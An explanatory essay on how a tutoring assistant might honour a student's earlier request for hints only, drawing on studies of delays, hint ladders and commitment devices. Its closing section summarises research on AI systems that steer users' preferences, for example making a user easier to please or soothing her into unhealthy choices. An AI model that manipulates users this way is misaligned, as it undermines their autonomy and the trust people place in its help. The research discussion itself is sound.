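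Evans and colleagues' program works only with movements on a small grid. A language model could extend the method to conversation by estimating how likely each kind of student is to write a particular message. Those estimates would need testing. Evans and colleagues judged their own program against human guesses, but they recognized that the guesses may be wrong.

### Students learn which reasons work

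If a new reason gets Lena the answer, she has an incentive to supply one, honest or not. In the worked example, only 10% of lapses came with a new reason. If students learned to supply reasons and that share rose above about 39%, a message with a new reason would be more than 60% likely to be a lapse, and the assistant would have to refuse everyone, including students with honest reasons.

Reasons that the assistant can check would be more reliable. If a student says the problem has a misprint, for example, the assistant can look for it. "My instructor gave us another week" is harder to test, and a student who can't think of a good excuse can ask another chatbot to write one. Better lie detection wouldn't be enough, because if Holton is right about temptation, many students who are lapsing will sincerely believe the reasons they give.

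### Mistakes may fall hardest on weaker students

A student who understands the material can explain why she needs an answer, for example by saying which step fails or showing that two methods give different results. A weaker student may have an equally good reason to give up on hints but be able to say only "I don't get it". Suppose weaker students give a clear new reason in 20% of their real changes of mind, compared with 60% for Lena. Under the rule from the worked example, the assistant would then refuse them in 80% of those cases, twice as often as it refuses Lena.

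Using a student's past requests to estimate the chance of a lapse could make this worse. Weaker students in the programming course used "See Solution" more, and students often pressed it because they were stuck. An assistant that treated these requests as lapses would be most suspicious of the students who most often needed help.

The assistant should therefore be slow to treat repeated failed attempts as a sign of temptation. If Lena has tried problem 4 three times and her third attempt contains the same error as her first, another hint of the same kind is unlikely to help, whatever her reason for asking.

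## What can an assistant do besides obeying or refusing?

If the assistant can't tell whether Lena has lapsed or changed her mind, it can choose a response that would do her little harm in either case. Researchers have tested several of these responses, though mostly on students who hadn't asked for a limit.

### A reminder and a question

The mildest response is to remind Lena what she asked for on Sunday and ask whether she still wants it. This helps if she has forgotten. It also requires her to say clearly whether she is dropping the rule, and gives her a chance to mention a misprint.

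The closest test used tutoring software from before chatbots. Murray and VanLehn (2005), in *Effects of Dissuading Unnecessary Help Requests While Providing Proactive Help*, told some students to ask for help only if they really needed it, and made them wait ten seconds for it. These students asked much less often than the others. Their scores didn't rise overall, though those who knew least at the start may have gained a little. Students who asked for less help also scored higher on the final test, but that may be because stronger students need less help.

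A reminder does little for a student who remembers the request but wants to go to bed. It may also come too late for a student who is used to asking for answers. *Self-Regulated Personal Contracts as a Harm Reduction Approach to Generative AI* cites research showing that if-then plans work better for starting new behavior than for changing strong habits. The students who said their contracts had changed their thinking often had no settled way of using AI beforehand.

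### A wait before she decides

Besides discouraging Lena from dropping her earlier request, a wait might change what she thinks is best. Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2022), in *Waiting to Choose*, tested this second effect by paying 122 online workers to complete tasks over two one-hour periods. Putting tasks off until the second period usually meant more work in total. Some workers decided how to split the tasks right after reading the rules, while others waited an hour before deciding. Those who waited put 17% more tasks in the first period than those who decided immediately, and they put every task there in 73% of their choices, compared with 46%.

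Another group waited an hour before reading the rules rather than after. This made no measurable difference, so people seem to have needed time to think about this particular choice. A further group decided immediately, but about work that would start an hour later. Planning ahead in this way produced only about 40% of the effect of waiting after reading the rules.

Imas and colleagues found a similar effect at a grocery store in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Customers received a coupon for one bag of flour, plus another bag for each day they kept it, up to five. When they could use the coupon the same day, 25% redeemed it at the first opportunity, compared with 9% when they had to wait a day.

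These results suggest that the assistant should tell Lena right away what she can have and when, then ask her again after the wait. If it released the answer automatically, she would never make the second decision, which is the one the workers who waited made better. The results are also slight evidence against relying on Sunday's request alone, since planning ahead helped less than having time to think.

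But the people in these experiments couldn't get what they wanted elsewhere, and they didn't have to stay up past midnight. In tutoring software, delaying hints and feedback seems to help students who tend to game the system, but a pause between hints can also lead students to look for another way to game it.

### One more attempt first

The assistant could promise Lena the answer if another try doesn't work. Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, had 131 adults each complete three Python tasks with three different tutors. The first tutor gave answers on request, and the second only asked questions. The third used a ladder of help for each decision the program required:

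1. It pointed to where the learner could find the answer.
2. It asked again with a specific hint.
3. It worked through a smaller problem of the same kind and asked the learner to apply the idea.
4. If none of this worked, it settled that one decision itself and returned to the first step for the next.

On a five-point scale, learners rated their frustration at 2.0 with the tutor that gave answers, 2.4 with the ladder and 2.7 with the tutor that only asked questions. The last two gave the full answer only if a learner said they were giving up or went through too many rounds without progress. This happened in 6% of sessions with the ladder and 16% with questions alone. People seem to tolerate waiting for an answer better when they can see that the wait will end.

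The ladder was less strict than the 6% suggests. The ladder tutor put its own code into the learner's workspace in 48% of sessions, compared with 24% for the answering tutor, and wrote about as many complete programs in the chat, but its learners had to discuss the decisions first. Hou and colleagues didn't test what learners remembered later.

Students can also rush through the steps. LearnLab's *Help abuse* reports that students in one unit of a geometry tutor misused the hints in 36% of their actions, or 14% if a run of rapid requests counts as one. So the assistant should look for a real attempt, and the length of a message is a poor guide to that. When learners in the Python study wrote about a different decision from the one they were stuck on, the ladder tutor later had to settle 65% of the open decisions itself, compared with 30% after a full explanation and 26% after a pasted plan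 or program. The 65% comes from only 20 decisions, but it makes sense that a short message about the right step is better than a long one about something else.

### Asking what kind of help she wants

When Lena writes "Just give me the answer", she doesn't say where she is stuck. In *HelpCoach*, Jin, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot add-on that rates how specific each question is. If a question is vague, the add-on shows a template where the student chooses a concept and a form of help, such as a hint, a check or a similar example. Students can skip the template, and did so for 8% of their questions.

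The researchers tested it with 40 college students learning web programming, 20 of whom had the add-on. By the second task, 65% of those students' first drafts were specific, compared with 34% in the other group. A week later, students who had used the add-on had improved on their pre-study scores by 1.9 points on a six-question test, while the others had improved by 0.3. That is an effect of 1.1 standard deviations, but only 30 students came back, so the true effect could easily be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.9 standard deviations.

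The groups didn't differ reliably in their gains right after the session, or in their self-reported self-regulation, either then or a week later. The difference in the specificity of their questions was no longer statistically significant once the add-on was gone.

More specific questions didn't get more targeted replies. The chatbot often gave more help than students wanted, and one student who asked for hints sometimes got the full answer. Jin and colleagues suggest that working out what to ask may itself have helped students learn. For Lena, the assistant could ask which step she is stuck on. This won't help if she already knows what she wants, and the add-on let students choose to be told the answer.

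### The answer now, a similar problem later

The assistant could also give Lena the full solution to problem 4 and then a similar problem to solve alone. This treats the solution as a worked example and suits a student who is really stuck. A full answer may teach her more if she explains it to herself. Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008) explored this using logs from a geometry tutor.

The student gets the second, similar problem when she already has the answer she wanted. For *Relying on LLMs* (2026), Lin, Huang and colleagues interviewed 16 computer science students in China, five of whom used AI to solve quiz problems. All five preferred to understand the solution when they had time, but four admitted that near a deadline they copied the answer and didn't return to it after submitting. The assistant should probably save the similar problem for the next day.

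### Involving a friend or teacher

Lena could arrange for a friend to get a message whenever she cancels the limit, which she could still do at any time. People want commitment devices more when others can see their choice, but this doesn't show that being seen helps them keep the commitment. The message could also backfire if Lena is embarrassed, because she can get the answer from another chatbot without her friend finding out. The instructors who designed the AI contracts avoided policing students partly because judgment can lead students to hide their AI use.

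She could instead let the friend or a teacher decide whether to lift the limit. They can listen to her reasons, but they may not be available. In the programming course described in *Closing the Loop* (2025), students could ask an instructor for help when AI hints weren't enough. They waited 13.5 hours on average for a reply, though instructors took only about 18 minutes after opening a request. AI hints took about 20 seconds. Few students asked an instructor, and those who did solved the problem before the reply in only a quarter of cases.

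At that average, a request Lena sends at 11 pm would get a reply at 12:30 the next afternoon. A roommate would reply sooner but might just say yes.

### She can open another chatbot

The main practical objection to all of these responses is that Lena may stop using the assistant. Lin and colleagues asked 16 students whether they would accept a chatbot that withheld answers. Six said that, for at least one kind of work, they would abandon a chatbot that refused them or switch to another model. Three said this about essays, three about programming projects and two about quizzes, with some overlap.

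These were predictions about an imagined refusal, and the students hadn't asked for the limit themselves. Lena may be more reluctant to leave. Still, her reluctance caps what the assistant can achieve. If k is the cost of getting out through the assistant and s is the cost of switching, she will choose the cheaper way:

effective exit cost = the smaller of k and s

On the earlier figures, she spends about 12 minutes on calculus if she is held to the work, and about one minute if she switches. So a wait or a form will hold her only if switching bothers her as much as another 11 minutes of calculus would. Making the wait longer doesn't raise s. It gives her more reason to leave, and if she does, she also loses the hints for the remaining problems and the next day's practice problem.

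The assistant can instead give the student more reason to keep working with it. The instructors in the interview study suggested encouragement, a simple points system and a promise to give the correct solution at the end. The promise seems the most useful, because a student who knows the answer is coming has less reason to look elsewhere. It also fits the Python study's finding that a ladder with an end frustrated people less than questions alone.

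### A two-minute conversation on Sunday

"Only hints, even if I ask for the answer" leaves a lot for the assistant to guess on Wednesday. It could settle most of this on Sunday by asking Lena about five things:

1. **Scope:** Which problems does the limit cover, and what counts as a hint? Lena might allow a worked example on a different problem but rule out the final answer, or the last line before it.
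2. **Duration:** When does it end? The default should be when the problem set is due.
3. **Exceptions:** When should the assistant give the answer anyway? She might list a misprint, a changed exam date, three serious attempts without progress, or wanting to compare her own result.
4. **Cancelling:** What must she say, and how soon does it take effect? She might choose one clear sentence and a 20-minute wait, with hints available in the meantime.
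5. **Wording:** What should the assistant say if she asks for the answer without giving a reason?

If waiting twenty minutes bothers the student about as much as doing twenty minutes of calculus, the delay is long enough to matter on an ordinary evening but still bearable on a bad night. If she knows she would open another app instead of waiting, she should choose a shorter delay or none.

The AI contracts included a useful sentence frame for students to state what they would do, in what situation and *because* of what. If Lena writes "because I have to do these without help in the exam", the assistant can quote that reason on Wednesday instead of inventing one.

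The conversation has to be short, since even a small burden can put people off committing. The assistant could suggest defaults and let Lena change only the ones she dislikes. It would also have to save the result so that it can be used in a new chat. Nobody has tested a conversation like this with students, so it is a proposal based on evidence about its parts.

### Wednesday, played twice

Suppose first that Lena is lapsing. At 11 pm she is tired, nothing has changed since Sunday, and she types "just give me the answer". The assistant quotes her earlier request and her reason for it once. It asks whether any of her exceptions applies and says she can have another hint now or cancel the limit. She cancels. The assistant tells her she can have the solution at 11:20 and offers a hint for the step where she stopped.

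The student may use the hint and finish the problem. Or she may watch a video for 20 minutes and still want the solution when the assistant asks again, in which case it gives her the solution and saves a similar problem for the next day. She has lost 20 minutes, and the assistant hasn't had to decide whether she was lapsing.

Now suppose her instructor has moved the exam from next Friday to this Friday. Lena still has two chapters to review, and another hour on problem 4 would be a poor use of the evening. She types the same five words. Her message gives no reason, so without the question about exceptions, the assistant might take it for a lapse. When it asks, she tells it about the exam. The assistant can't check this, but she listed a changed exam date as an exception on Sunday, so it gives her the solution immediately and asks which topics she wants to cover next.

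A student who is lapsing could invent the same story about an exam being moved. If Lena does this once, it hardly matters. If she says every Wednesday that the exam has moved, the assistant could suggest the next Sunday that she drop that exception or the whole limit.

### When serving her wishes changes them

The setup conversation leaves open which of a student's wishes the assistant should serve when they change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with a case very like Lena's. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard this and order fast food.

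The researchers write θ for a person's state of mind, including preferences and beliefs, and R_θ for how a person in that state rates what the assistant does. An assistant could try to maximize any of three totals over an interaction that starts at time 0 and ends at time H:

- **The earlier self's ratings:** Σ R_θ₀, which judges every step by what the person wanted at the start
- **The present self's ratings:** Σ R_θₜ, which judges each step by what the person wants at that time
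- **The later self's ratings:** Σ R_θ_H, which judges every step by what the person wants at the end

Serving a person's earlier self can lock them into old preferences. In one example, a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and it keeps encouraging those patterns even if he would have come to question them. An assistant that followed only what Lena wanted on Sunday would keep giving her just hints after the exam moved, unless she had thought of that exception. It would even have a reason to talk her out of changing her mind.

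Serving the student's present self has its own risk, because an assistant that adds up her ratings over time can gain by making her easier to please. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system that can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates them −100 at first, but seeing them changes him so that he rates later ones +100. Over three or more rounds, the system scores best by changing him this way. Similarly, a tutor that a student rates every evening would get higher ratings if she stopped caring whether she did her own work.

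An assistant that serves the later self has the most freedom to steer the user, because objections along the way don't count. Alice's assistant could soothe her worries about her health until she is happy with fast food. Lena's regret on Friday and her request the following Sunday are also weaker evidence than they seemed earlier, because the assistant can influence both. If it refuses her and then praises her discipline, she may be glad of the refusal and ask for another mainly because of the praise.

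Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find that each either encourages unwanted influence or is too cautious. Their most cautious proposal allows an action only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as having no assistant. Hints would probably pass this test for Lena on both days. Giving her the answer might fail, because on Sunday she would rather struggle alone than copy. But the test compares the assistant's help only with having no assistant, and Lena also has other chatbots.

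Steering can be beneficial, and the researchers point out that influence may be the main benefit of an educational assistant. A good calculus teacher hopes that students will come to like calculus. Agreeing on the wording in advance at least lets Lena choose how the assistant will try to influence her. The assistant should use that wording only once on Wednesday, because repeating it until she gave in would enforce her earlier request by wearing her down.
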